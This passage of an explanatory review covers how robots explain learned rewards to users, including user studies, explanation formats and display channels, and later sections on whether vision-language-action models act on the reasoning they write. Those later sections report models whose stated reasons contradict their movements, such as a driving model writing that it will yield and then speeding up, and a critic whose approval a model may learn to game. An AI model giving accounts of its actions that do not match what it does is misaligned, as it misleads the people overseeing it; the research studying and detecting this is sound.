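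Twelve people then tested the method on a computer by watching pairs of simulated movements. The study compared the informed prior with an ordinary one, each with and without explanations. Participants answered ten questions about each of two tasks. The initial demonstrations, which came from a simulated teacher and were the same for everyone, had neglected either the laptop or the person.

Both the informed prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and using them together improved it the most. Using either one alone was also better than using neither, with no significant difference between the prior alone and the explanation alone.

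The benefit of explanations alone is surprising, because in the simulations an explanation without the informed prior eventually made the results worse. One possible reason is that the simulated users weighed all the features consistently even without help, which real people may find hard. A hint about where to look could make people's answers more reliable. The study also stopped at ten questions, perhaps before the disadvantages built up. Because the method interprets answers differently whenever it gives an explanation, the study can't separate the effect on people from the effect on the software.

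Unlike in the earlier study, explanations also made the work easier. The average workload score fell from about 25 to 17, and participants found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But again they didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. Some liked being told what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

The researchers also ran some of the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the initial teaching had neglected the cat, the knife still passed much closer to it after ten ordinary preference queries than after queries based on the informed prior. A separate problem was that the software measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the edge and still count as far away. A user who hears "distance to the stove" would probably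 think of the distance to its edge.

### When the robot names the wrong feature

Participants in both user studies received only correct explanations. In the first study, the explanation always named the feature that the initial demonstrations had neglected. In the second, the software received the true grouping of the features in every condition. The studies therefore show what correct explanations can achieve, but not how people respond to wrong ones. Testing that would require a group that receives wrong explanations.

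In the simulations of the follow-up method, the software sometimes classified a well-taught feature as underspecified. It then discarded a good estimate, and the robot performed worse until new answers had replaced the lost information.

The opposite mistake could last longer. Suppose the user neglected the laptop in her demonstrations, but the robot reports that it is unsure about height above the table. If she is cooperative, she focuses more on height and less on the laptop. The May method then bases its estimate for the laptop mostly on the original, misleading demonstrations rather than the new ones. The October method keeps the misleading estimate and interprets each answer as being about height alone. Either way, the user's effort does not correct the real fault, and she has little reason to be suspicious because height is a sensible thing for the robot to ask about.

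The robot may also fail to ask. In the original coffee-table layout, every path kept the cup 20 centimetres further from the person than from the laptop, so the two distances always varied by the same amount. The user took the wide detour every time, and neither distance changed much. The variance test would probably count this as evidence that she had paid attention to both. It treats features as varying independently, although Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they are often correlated in practice. The arm would then ask about neither distance, and the user could easily assume that it had understood both.

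## Choosing the form of the explanation and the channel

Once the software has worked out what to report, a designer has to decide what the user will see, hear or feel. A sentence can name a feature the robot is uncertain about without saying what the robot plans to do about it, while a rollout shows only the plan. Every form leaves something out, so the choice depends on what the user has to do next and how much attention she can spare.

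### Six ways to explain a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides explanations of weighted-sum rewards into two groups. *Feature-space* explanations describe the features and their weights. *Policy-space* explanations show what the robot does and how good or bad its options are. The table below applies the three types in each group to the coffee arm in the layout with the laptop at the far end.

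| Group | Kind of explanation | What the coffee arm could show |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Full reward | Laptop 0, person 2, path length −1 |
| Feature space | Subset of features | Person 2 |
| Feature space | Abstraction | One weight for "safety" and one for "efficiency" |
| Policy space | Trajectories | The best path and the worst path |
| Policy space | Policy summary | The fork in the path, where a wrong turn costs most |
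| Policy space | Decomposed reward | Path beside the laptop: person +1.4, length −1.0, laptop 0 |

A ranking of features is shorter than a list of weights, but it depends on the units just as much. It also doesn't show how the arm trades one feature against another. If the weight for the person were 1.1 instead of 2, the ranking would stay the same, but the arm would no longer take a half-metre detour to keep the cup 30 centimetres further from someone.

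The robot can state the trade-off in words: "I'll take a path up to 60 centimetres longer to stay 30 centimetres further from a person. Distance from the laptop makes no difference to me." This gives the same information as the three weights, in units the user can picture.

### Measuring what the user understood

Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of understanding. In the free-response test, people describe in their own words how the robot decides. In the feature-selection test, they pick the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones and give them relative weights. The score for both tests is the number of features and pairwise rankings that the person got right, divided by the total number that either the person or the robot has.

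Suppose the coffee user believes that the arm gives the most weight to the person, then the laptop, then path length. Her belief contains six items, made up of three features and three pairwise rankings. The arm actually uses two features, person and path length, and ranks person above path length. All three of these items are among her six, so she scores 0.5.

The other two tests concern behaviour. People choose the robot's preferred trajectory from several, and the score is the share of correct choices. They also draw the path they think is best for the robot, which receives the score

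BD = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ\*)

where ξ\* is the robot's best path and ξ_H the one the person drew. The researchers intend this score to be comparable with the others, but it isn't always. In the new layout, the arm's best path has a reward of 0.4 and the middle path, which the user would draw, has −0.2. Her score is therefore −0.5. In the teaching layout the best path has a reward of exactly 0, so the formula divides by zero. An engineer could avoid both problems by measuring her path on a scale from the worst possible reward to the best.

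Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found in an experiment that the four measures reflect two components. One is how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's, and the other is how closely the resulting behaviour matches. A designer should test both, since a user may be able to recite the weights and still draw the wrong path.

### What happened as the reward grew

In their 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah planned tests in four settings: a simple grid, the video game Lunar Lander, a navigation task with threats and waypoints, and the same navigation task with the participant also monitoring a second robot on rocky ground. They expected feature-space explanations to work better in simple settings and policy-space explanations in complex ones.

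*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experimental results for rewards with different numbers of features. With more features, people's workload rose and their understanding fell. Giving the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions supported understanding better than all the other forms except giving the reward directly. Both of these forms describe features, so the results lend little support to the idea that examples become the better form of explanation as the number of features grows.

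The order changes when the forms are compared by the effort they require. Full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload, while abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants when the reward was complex. A grouped list therefore suits users better than a full one unless they have time to study the full list.

The full list may have an advantage partly because two of the four proposed measures test knowledge of features and weights, which the list supplies. A list works only if the features mean something to the user, so the result doesn't apply to a reward network with thousands of unnamed values.

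Two partial explanations can also work better together. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people studied a software agent playing a simple strategy game. Each saw saliency maps, bars that split the expected reward into its parts, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

### Grouping features without hiding a gap

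An abstraction is easier to read because it merges features, but merging can hide a fault. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned separate weights for its distance from four objects, with values of 1.0 for a phone, 1.1 for a tablet, 0.9 for a camera and 0 for a laptop. A designer who groups the objects by name would report that the robot keeps clear of electronics, with an average weight of 0.75. The user would believe this and leave her laptop on the worktop, even though the robot has not learned to keep clear of it.

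Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate groups automatically from the rewards. Their software looks for labels Z that maximise

I(Y; Z) − c · I(X; Z)

The first term is the number of bits a label gives about the reward Y. The second is the number of bits the label retains about the features X, which the researchers call its complexity. The constant c sets how strongly the software penalises complexity. As c rises, the software merges more cases, starting with those that have similar rewards.

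For the kitchen robot, suppose that each of the four objects is equally likely to be on the worktop. The error below is the average squared difference between an object's weight and the average weight for its label.

| Labels on the screen | Complexity in bits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Each object separately | 2.00 | 0 |
| "Phone, tablet or camera" and "laptop" | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| "Electronics" | 0 | 0.19 |

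The middle option cuts complexity by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy, and it keeps the laptop visible. A designer can use the error to catch a misleading group before any user sees it. But groups based on reward may be hard to name. For example, if the robot also ignored forks, the software could group them with the laptop.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict how people respond. Participants saw abstract explanations of rewards in a grid-navigation task and in a task about collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, more complex explanations were associated with a higher workload, and larger errors in the explanations were associated with a poorer understanding of the features. Larger errors were also associated with poorer predictions of behaviour in the grid task, but not in the colour task, where the abstractions were harder to visualise. An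 explanation with good groups can therefore still fail if it is presented in a confusing picture.

### Answering the user's own questions

A user who wants to know one thing shouldn't have to read a list or sit through a series of examples. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a way for a robot to answer questions about its own policy. As Habibian and colleagues describe it in their survey, the software matches the user's question to a template such as "When do you {action}?" and searches for the states in which the robot takes that action. It then looks for a logical combination of *predicates* that describes those states. Predicates are true-or-false statements with wording attached. If the user asks when the robot inspects a part, it might answer that it does so when the part is the wrong size or shape.

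Suppose the user asks the coffee arm, "When do you take the wide path?" The designer has supplied two predicates.

| Person near the direct path | Laptop near the direct path | Path the arm takes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wide |
| Yes | No | Wide |
| No | Yes | Direct |
| No | No | Direct |

A complete answer would be "when a person and a laptop are near, or when a person is near and a laptop is not." The laptop makes no difference, so the software can shorten this to "when a person is near." The user expected the answer to mention the laptop, so when it doesn't, she knows that something is wrong.

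The same method can also mislead the user. If the software searches only states recorded during teaching, when the person always sat behind the laptop, it finds only the first and last rows. "When a laptop is near" then fits the data as well as "when a person is near" and is just as short. If the software picks the laptop, the user hears the false explanation she expected. An engineer can prevent this by having the planner compute the arm's path for the missing combinations. Otherwise, the arm should add that it has never seen a laptop without a person.

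The answer also depends on which predicates the designer defined. If the arm swerves whenever a phone is on the table but there is no predicate for phones, the software can't include them in its answer. A predicate like "near" reduces a distance to yes or no, so a short rule that uses it may have exceptions. The arm could report how many of the states it searched fit the rule.

The user's reply to an explanation can also be useful. Habibian and colleagues cite a system by Brawer and colleagues (2023) that lets a person answer the robot's explanation with an instruction, such as not to inspect parts because of their size. The robot then temporarily changes its policy.

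Sometimes the user wants to know why the arm didn't do something else. If she asks why it avoided the middle path, it could answer that the middle path would have brought the cup 30 centimetres closer to the person. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several forms of explanation for people working with an artificial agent, including decision trees, natural language, similar cases and counterfactuals like this one. It reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. Showing the user "87% sure" would therefore be a poor substitute for the answer about the middle path.

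After correcting a robot, the user wants to know what has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) treats this as a different problem from understanding a fixed policy. A question-answering robot could answer the same question under its old and new policies and report the difference: "I used to take the wide path only near people. Now I also take it near laptops."

### Speech, screens and augmented reality

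A robot can present the same explanation through sight, sound or touch. Speech leaves the user's hands and eyes free, and she can hear it from anywhere in the room. Habibian and colleagues cite a study by Struckmeier and colleagues (2019) in which short, focused spoken explanations helped people identify errors in a robot's policy more accurately than longer ones did. This is only indirect evidence that such explanations help people teach the robot, because a user who spots an error still has to correct it. But a voice can also suggest emotions the designer didn't intend, such as annoyance. A list of nine weights is better as text, because the user can reread it.

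A screen can show almost anything, but it draws the user's eyes away from the robot and flattens the scene, so a cup that passes directly over a laptop might seem to pass behind it. Augmented reality (AR) avoids both problems by drawing markers in the user's view of the real room, usually through a headset. When Diehl and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether simulated trajectories were correct, people preferred AR to a screen but made errors at the same rate with both.

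AR can also label real objects with what the robot takes them to be, as in a system by Wang and colleagues (2023) that the survey describes. Such labels would help expose a fault that a correct list of weights can't reveal. If the user saw the label "placemat" over her laptop, she would know at once that the camera was the problem.

Habibian and colleagues compared a screen with a headset in their own experiment. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a small chair by stopping it and guiding it to the right positions. The robot learned by imitation, so it had no reward function to report. The software trained several neural networks on the same corrections and averaged their outputs to get the next position. If the networks disagreed by more than a set threshold, the software treated the robot as unsure.

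Each person taught the arm under three conditions. In one, the arm's movements were their only feedback. In another, a monitor showed the learned positions as spheres, green where the robot was confident and red where it wasn't. In the third, an AR headset displayed these markers in the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the user's wrist when the arm approached a position it was unsure of.

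When participants saw only the arm's movement, they misjudged which chair leg it was working on in 35% of trials, and so corrected it for something it wasn't trying to do. With either display, they were right every time. This is a fairly easy test, because the markers show where the arm is heading. The robot's accuracy after teaching is more convincing evidence. It reached the correct positions more accurately when participants had taught it using the monitor than when they had relied on movement alone (p < 0.05), and most accurately when they had used the headset and wristband (p < 0.001 against each of the others).

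Participants rated the monitor highest overall, partly because the headset was heavy, even though they taught the robot less well with the monitor than with the headset and wristband. Only the monitor raised their trust significantly above its level with movement alone. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would therefore have chosen the less effective display. Participants always used the headset and wristband together, so the study can't separate the benefit of one from that of the other.

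A green sphere can also be in the wrong place, because networks trained on the same corrections can all give the same wrong position. The user can still catch the mistake because she sees where the sphere is. With only the wristband, she would feel nothing and could assume that the position was right.

### Lights, sound and touch

Lights suit messages with only a few possible values, such as "working", "unsure" and "stuck". Habibian and colleagues describe a skin of LEDs that Tang and colleagues (2019) wrapped around a robot arm. The lights showed the arm's intention and status simply enough for one person to monitor and teach several robots. The survey gives no figure for their effect on the quality of teaching. People have to learn a light code before it can help them. Most viewers misread Simon's coloured ears, for example.

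Sounds can attract the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere. Pourmehr and colleagues (2013) based a robot's sounds on social conventions, and participants understood them as a request for help. Here too, the survey doesn't report whether people taught the robot better. A beep also can't indicate which feature is the problem.

Users can feel a signal without looking or listening. Mullen and colleagues (2021) gave teachers a wristband that vibrated whenever the robot was unsure of its next action, and used AR to show what the robot had learned. Teams performed better with both than with AR or the wristband alone, which provides evidence on the question the chair experiment left open.

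A *haptic display*, one that the user feels, can also sit on the robot itself. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) wrapped inflatable displays around several joints of an arm. When the robot was unsure how to move a joint, the display there inflated under the teacher's hand, so she could feel which joint the doubt was about. This works well for doubts about joints, but a doubt about the laptop doesn't naturally correspond to any part of the arm. *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a dissertation on this line of research, reports that feedback to the teacher improved several aspects of what a robot learned from being guided by hand.

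### Combining channels

Research cited in the survey suggests using vision for continuous information, such as a planned path, and touch or sound for occasional alerts. Sending the same message through several channels can also help. Kassem and colleagues (2022) gave people identical navigation information through virtual reality, sound and touch. The visual version worked best on its own, but all three together worked better. However, Diethelm and colleagues (2021) found that badly combined signals can confuse people and reduce their trust.

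For the coffee arm, a reasonable combination would be a written summary before use, markers on the tabletop during teaching, and a vibration when the latest push doesn't fit any known feature. The table lists the situations in which these and other messages are useful.

| Content to convey | User's situation | Suitable form | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a few named features | Has time to read before use | Full list, or sentences that state the trade-offs | Direct information worked at every reward size in the 2022 letter |
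| Weights of many features | Busy with other tasks | Groups of features with similar weights, on a screen | Lower workload in the 2022 letter; Sanneman and colleagues link a larger error to poorer understanding |
| When the robot takes an action | Has a specific question | Short rule, with any untested cases | Hayes and Shah supply the method; its effect on teaching is unknown |
| Behaviour that is hard to describe | Can watch before use | Selected examples that cover every strategy | Beat random scenes in the driving study, but only narrowly |
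| Which feature is uncertain | About to teach again | Sentence naming the feature, plus the planned movement | The sentence helped together with changes to the learning software; the added movement is untested |
| Where the arm will go next | Guiding the arm by hand | Markers in AR or on a monitor | More accurate learning in the 12-person study by Habibian and colleagues |
| That the robot is unsure now | Looking elsewhere | Vibration, alongside a visual display | AR and wristband together beat either alone for Mullen and colleagues |
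| Which joint is uncertain | Hands on the arm | Inflatable display at that joint | A working system; the survey gives no measured effect |

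## Robots that state their reasoning in words before acting

The explanations described so far come from software that reads out or demonstrates what a robot has learned. Some vision-language-action models generate their own. Before moving the robot, such a model produces a few sentences, called a *reasoning trace*, about the scene, the planned action and the reason for it. The trace may have had little to do with the movement, but a user will readily take it for the robot's reasons because it is in ordinary language and appears before the robot moves.

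### From picture to text to movement

Suppose a vision-language-action model now controls the robot carrying the coffee. It learned from recordings of the user's demonstrations, in which a person always sat behind the laptop. Given an image of the table, it writes: "An open laptop stands on the table, and a person sits behind it. Coffee could damage the laptop, so the cup should stay well clear of it. Take the wide path."

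The model generates this text piece by piece from the picture, the instruction and the words it has already written. It then adds the finished text to its input and calculates the next few movements. DeepThinkVLA, a model for robots that handle objects, calculates ten small steps at a time, then looks again and writes a new trace. If o is the picture and instruction, z the trace and a the action, the model's probabilities are

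π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The last term contains the picture o as well as the text z, so the model can calculate the movement from the picture without using the text.

Training a model on text and movement together doesn't ensure that it acts on what it writes. Each training example combines a picture, reasoning text and a demonstrated movement. One penalty measures how far the model's text is from the example text, and another measures how far its movement is from the demonstrated one. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the two penalties equal weight. Neither penalty rises just because the model ignores its own text. In the coffee recordings, every picture shows a person and every path is wide, so the model can learn to avoid the person and, separately, to write about the laptop.

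The example traces may themselves have been written after the fact. For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini model write traces for recorded drives. Gemini was given the car's path and speed over the next six seconds and had to write a justification without mentioning either. Nobody recorded the driver's actual reasons, so a model trained on such text learns which reasons sound right for a given manoeuvre.

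### What developers claim for visible reasoning

Developers present the trace as a way to understand and correct the robot. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) attributes this claim to Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced written reasoning for these models and argued that people could inspect and correct the plan. When Zawalski's team rewrote the trace once per attempt using human feedback, success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster version of the same system, also credits the text with making the model easier to interpret. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026), which combines text with generated images, lists "more inspectable robot decision processes" among its possible benefits but warns that the images can become out of date when the surroundings change.

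The rise to 80% is good evidence that people can sometimes steer a robot through its text. It doesn't show that the reasons in the text matter, since the robot might respond only to the name of the next object.

### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reflects the decision

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe scenes might help a model recognise obstacles even if the reasons it states don't affect how it moves.

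For example, a car that finds a fallen tree in its lane might write that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows it to cross, and then change lanes. The stated reasoning is faithful only if these facts cause the lane change, so without the tree, the car should carry straight on.

The researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, to see whether better driving goes with better reasoning. One version had learned only from examples, while the other had then also trained by trial and error. For 200 recorded scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had predicted the human driver's path more accurately.

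The further training reduced sideways errors most reliably when it also improved the explanation. But it also reduced them where both versions' explanations matched the scene equally poorly, and in some scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier version's explanation. The researchers call the link between reasoning and driving weak and inconclusive. With 200 scenes divided among several categories, some comparisons rest on few cases. The researchers didn't change any of the explanations, so they couldn't show whether a particular explanation had influenced a particular path.

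### Five checks on a chain of reasoning

Foutter and colleagues' own driving model reasons in a fixed order. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies what it is about to do (z₂), chooses a manoeuvre, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list (z₃), and then produces a trajectory (a) of 24 points covering six seconds. They check five pairs of stages for consistency. This table uses invented failures for the coffee robot.

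| Pair | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Image and scene | Is the description true of the picture? | The robot describes the laptop as a placemat |
| Scene and justification | Do the reasons follow from the description? | The robot gives a cat as its reason, but described no cat |
| Justification and manoeuvre | Does the choice follow from the reasons? | The robot wants to protect the laptop but chooses the path beside it |
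| Manoeuvre and trajectory | Does the movement carry out the choice? | The robot chooses the wide path but goes straight |
| Justification and trajectory | Does the movement do what the reasons call for? | The robot wants to go slowly but speeds up along the wide path |

The first check can fail even when the rest of the reasoning is sound. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes a bicycle as yellow, apparently because there is a yellow bus nearby. The model's answer follows from its reasoning even though that reasoning doesn't match the picture.

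Each of the five checks R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The trace's overall score is their product, so a single failure makes it 0.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass every check. They define a strictly faithful model as one that generates each stage only from the stage before:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Here the picture influences only the scene description, and everything that determines the movement has to pass through the text. A perfect judge could therefore trace each stage back to the earlier ones and find all five pairs consistent, so a failed check would show that the model is not faithful in this sense.

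Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. In the teaching layout, the coffee robot describes the laptop correctly, gives a sensible reason to avoid it, chooses the wide path and takes it. It passes all five checks, but it may have calculated the movement from the person's position alone.

One weakness of the proof is that it assumes a stage generated from the previous one will also make sense given that stage. A robot that opened its gripper whenever it wrote "grasp" would fail the checks, even though its text determined its movement. A second weakness is that the strict definition is very hard for a real car to meet, because "keep to the lane" doesn't specify where the road bends, so the car has to look at the road again to calculate its path.

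### Training a model to pass the checks

Checking every trace by hand would take too long, so the researchers trained a *critic* called Pinocchio, a second model that judges whether two stages are consistent. Gemini labelled 40,000 training examples for it, some with deliberate inconsistencies. On 100 traces that four people had also labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. On 250 new traces, Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's labels was 87%, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

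The researchers then trained the driving model further on about 100,000 scenes and rewarded it for accurate trajectories and for traces that Pinocchio judged consistent. For comparison, they trained other versions with different rewards. The table shows results for about 20,000 new scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge.

| Reward in further training | Trajectory error | Scene fits image | Trajectory fits justification | All five checks passed |
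|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectory and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. On American scenes, the gains were about 2 and 17 points. The model trained with Pinocchio drove slightly less accurately than the one trained for accuracy alone, and nearly four in ten of its traces still failed at least one check.

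Gemini supplied the critic's training labels and also scored the final results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to produce what Gemini scores highly. The critic's weaknesses also carried over to the results. Pinocchio was least accurate on the two checks that involve the scene description, and the model trained to agree with expert reasoning did better on both.

For a harder test, the researchers had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. Gemini again judged the responses, which had to recognise the hazard in the text and react to it for that reason. The model trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold gain is therefore a difference between about five scenes and three, far too few to establish that one model is better. None of the models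 had trained on generated images.

When a cyclist appeared in the road, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. A passenger who read either trace would have expected the car to brake.

### Matching the movement to the plan at run time

The robot studied by Wu, Li and colleagues may write a plan to pick up a tin of soup but then reach for the cream cheese. The researchers try to catch such mismatches before the robot moves. In their smallest set of familiar tasks, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

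A method called SEAL generates ten possible movement sequences for each step of the plan. It simulates each sequence up to the point where the robot would write its next plan. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, then compares the starting picture, the predicted final picture and the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

In simulation, with 50 trials per task, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the camera position and background, its success rate fell to 45%, but this was more than 17% better than the next-best method.

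The method can only choose among the movements the model proposes, and GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between gripper and object. The method also predicted each outcome with the same simulator that ran the test, an advantage a physical robot would lack. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them.

Wu and colleagues call a match between plan and outcome "faithfulness", but a user needs more than that from an explanation. SEAL would make sure that the coffee robot took the wide path it had announced. The user could then predict the robot's next movement from the text, but SEAL would not test the robot's claim that it was protecting the laptop.

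### Changing the text or the scene

Testing the stated reason requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of the process. Foutter and colleagues describe two. If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in the car's trace, the car should turn right. If someone removes the obstacle from the picture, the car should no longer swerve. They give these as illustrations and don't report results for them. The table applies both interventions to the coffee robot.

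| Intervention | If the movement changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "wide path" with "direct path" in the text and keep the picture | The text influences the movement | The robot bypasses this part of the text |
| Remove the laptop from the picture but leave the person | The laptop influences the movement, through the text or directly | The laptop was probably not the reason |

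An engineer needs both tests. If the robot passes only the first, it follows the words "wide path" but may have written them because of the person rather than the laptop. If it passes only the second, it responds to the laptop but may not use the text it wrote. The engineer should also try meaningless text, because any unfamiliar input might disturb the movement.

### Forcing an action partway through the trace

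Cutting the trace short is another kind of intervention. Duan, Zhang and colleagues use this *early-answering test* on a robot that always reasons in the same order. It restates the task, then writes a plan, the current subtask, the next move and the objects it can see. The researchers make it choose an action Aᵢ after only i steps and compare this with the action A that it chooses after the full trace:

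AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

This measure adds up the differences between the two actions in each direction. Suppose the full trace leads the arm to move 2 centimetres forward and 1 down, while the plan alone leads it 2 forward and 1 to the side. The total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A large total means the later steps changed the action, while a total near zero means the robot had effectively settled on its action before writing them.

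The researchers averaged this measure over 1,000 steps of simulated tasks. It was notably low when the robot had not yet written any reasoning, so the robot tended to choose a similar action with or without reasoning. They suggest this is because they built the model from OpenVLA, which acts without writing anything first. A high value is harder to interpret, since unfinished reasoning may confuse the robot.

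Duan and colleagues developed the test to check whether faster reasoning was still faithful. Their robot originally took about 5 seconds per step in simulation. One faster version reuses text from the previous step and writes several parts at once, which cut the time to 2.2 seconds with little drop in its test score. Another acts immediately and updates the text in the background. It took only 0.7 seconds per step but generally scored lower on the test, probably because its text lagged behind its movements. A user reading that text may therefore see reasons for a slightly earlier situation.

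### Newer results from robots that handle objects

Trinh, Azam and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks that all use the same scene, so the robot can identify its task only from language. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning trace or in both, and ran 600 attempts for each combination.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
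| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot was given the wrong instruction, a correct trace raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, and it helped in all ten tasks. The text therefore influences this robot's movements. But success was still 38 points below the normal rate, whereas the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

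The influence also depends on the task. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene determines more of what the robot has to do, wrong object names in the trace reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that pictures tend to outweigh instructions when the scene makes the goal clear.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) reports less encouraging results for the same robot. The study examined every trace in which the robot stated that it would grasp or release something. The gripper then moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the remaining 76.1%.

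Some of the cases in which the gripper did not move may be harmless, since a robot might mention a grasp while its arm is still on the way to the object. The movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain by timing. When the robot wrote that it would release an object, its gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

The researchers also replaced the robot's text in 100 simulated attempts and kept the instruction correct.

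| Text the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% |
| A correct trace | 89% |
| Its own trace with the chosen action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of these differences is significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The replacements changed the gripper commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the affected movement sequences, but not in the direction the new text specified. The text therefore affected the movements, but its meaning didn't reliably determine how.

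The two studies are compatible. Trinh and colleagues gave the robot a wrong instruction, so only the trace identified the right object, whereas Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the robot could still identify the object from that. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its trace to identify the object when nothing else does, but largely ignores what it writes there about its own hand. Seeing the robot go to the right cup would therefore not give a user good reason to trust the statement "I am releasing the cup."

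Karnik and colleagues also built software that detects a trace likely to be wrong and steers the model towards better wording as it writes. With DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the task success rate barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

The same software raised the share of correct traces from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, from 75.9% to 90.0%. Among the 300 simulated drives that the original model had handled worst, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the model planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight ahead was green, but it was turning left and its own arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with a correct version, the car slowed to stop. Claude Opus 5, another AI model, judged which traces were correct, and a different judge found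 a smaller improvement on a sample of 100 scenes. The fall in collisions doesn't depend on either judge.

This is consistent with the human evaluation of Alpamayo, because a driving model can respond to corrections in its text and also improve in ways that its text doesn't reflect. But the contrast with DeepThinkVLA means developers can't assume that a result from one model holds for another.

### Reasoning without words

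Some developers doubt that text is suitable for controlling a robot at all. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, a technical report from the robot developer AIRoA, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that written steps are too coarse. "Pick up the cup" covers many successive movements, so it gives little guidance about the next one. Words are also poor at conveying exact positions and forces.

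Their model instead calculates numerical "thoughts" and uses them to plan its movements. During training, a second copy of the model predicts the right movements from the same thoughts, which helps the first copy learn to produce thoughts useful for acting. The developers also removed a shortcut that would have let the model plan individual movements without using the thoughts. On two real robots, the average success rate for parts of tasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5, a widely used model.

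This design ties the movement more closely to the reasoning, but the model never turns that reasoning into text the user can read. To find out what the reasoning represents, an engineer has to use methods such as probes.

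## Checking an explanation and acting on a failed check

Every explanation of what a robot has learned, whether a list of weights, a chosen movement or a written reason, implies something about what the robot will do in new situations. A user can therefore test the explanation without understanding the software behind it.

### Predicting before watching

The user picks a situation that was not used in the teaching and predicts from the explanation what the robot will do there. She writes the prediction down first, because a vague explanation can seem to fit almost any movement afterwards. She then runs the robot, in simulation if a mistake could do damage, and compares its movement with both her prediction and what she wants.

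| Movement matches the explanation | Movement matches her wishes | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Try a harder situation |
| Yes | No | Teach the robot, using the explanation as a guide |
| No | Yes | Distrust the explanation, although the robot behaved well |
| No | No | Stop using the robot there and get a new explanation before teaching |

When the laptop is at the far end of the table, the coffee arm's message "Keeping clear of the laptop" leads the user to expect the path down the middle. The arm goes beside the laptop instead, so she can't trust the message. If a screen had shown a weight of 0 for the laptop and 2 for the person, she could have predicted the movement correctly. She would then know that the explanation was accurate and that the arm needed more teaching.

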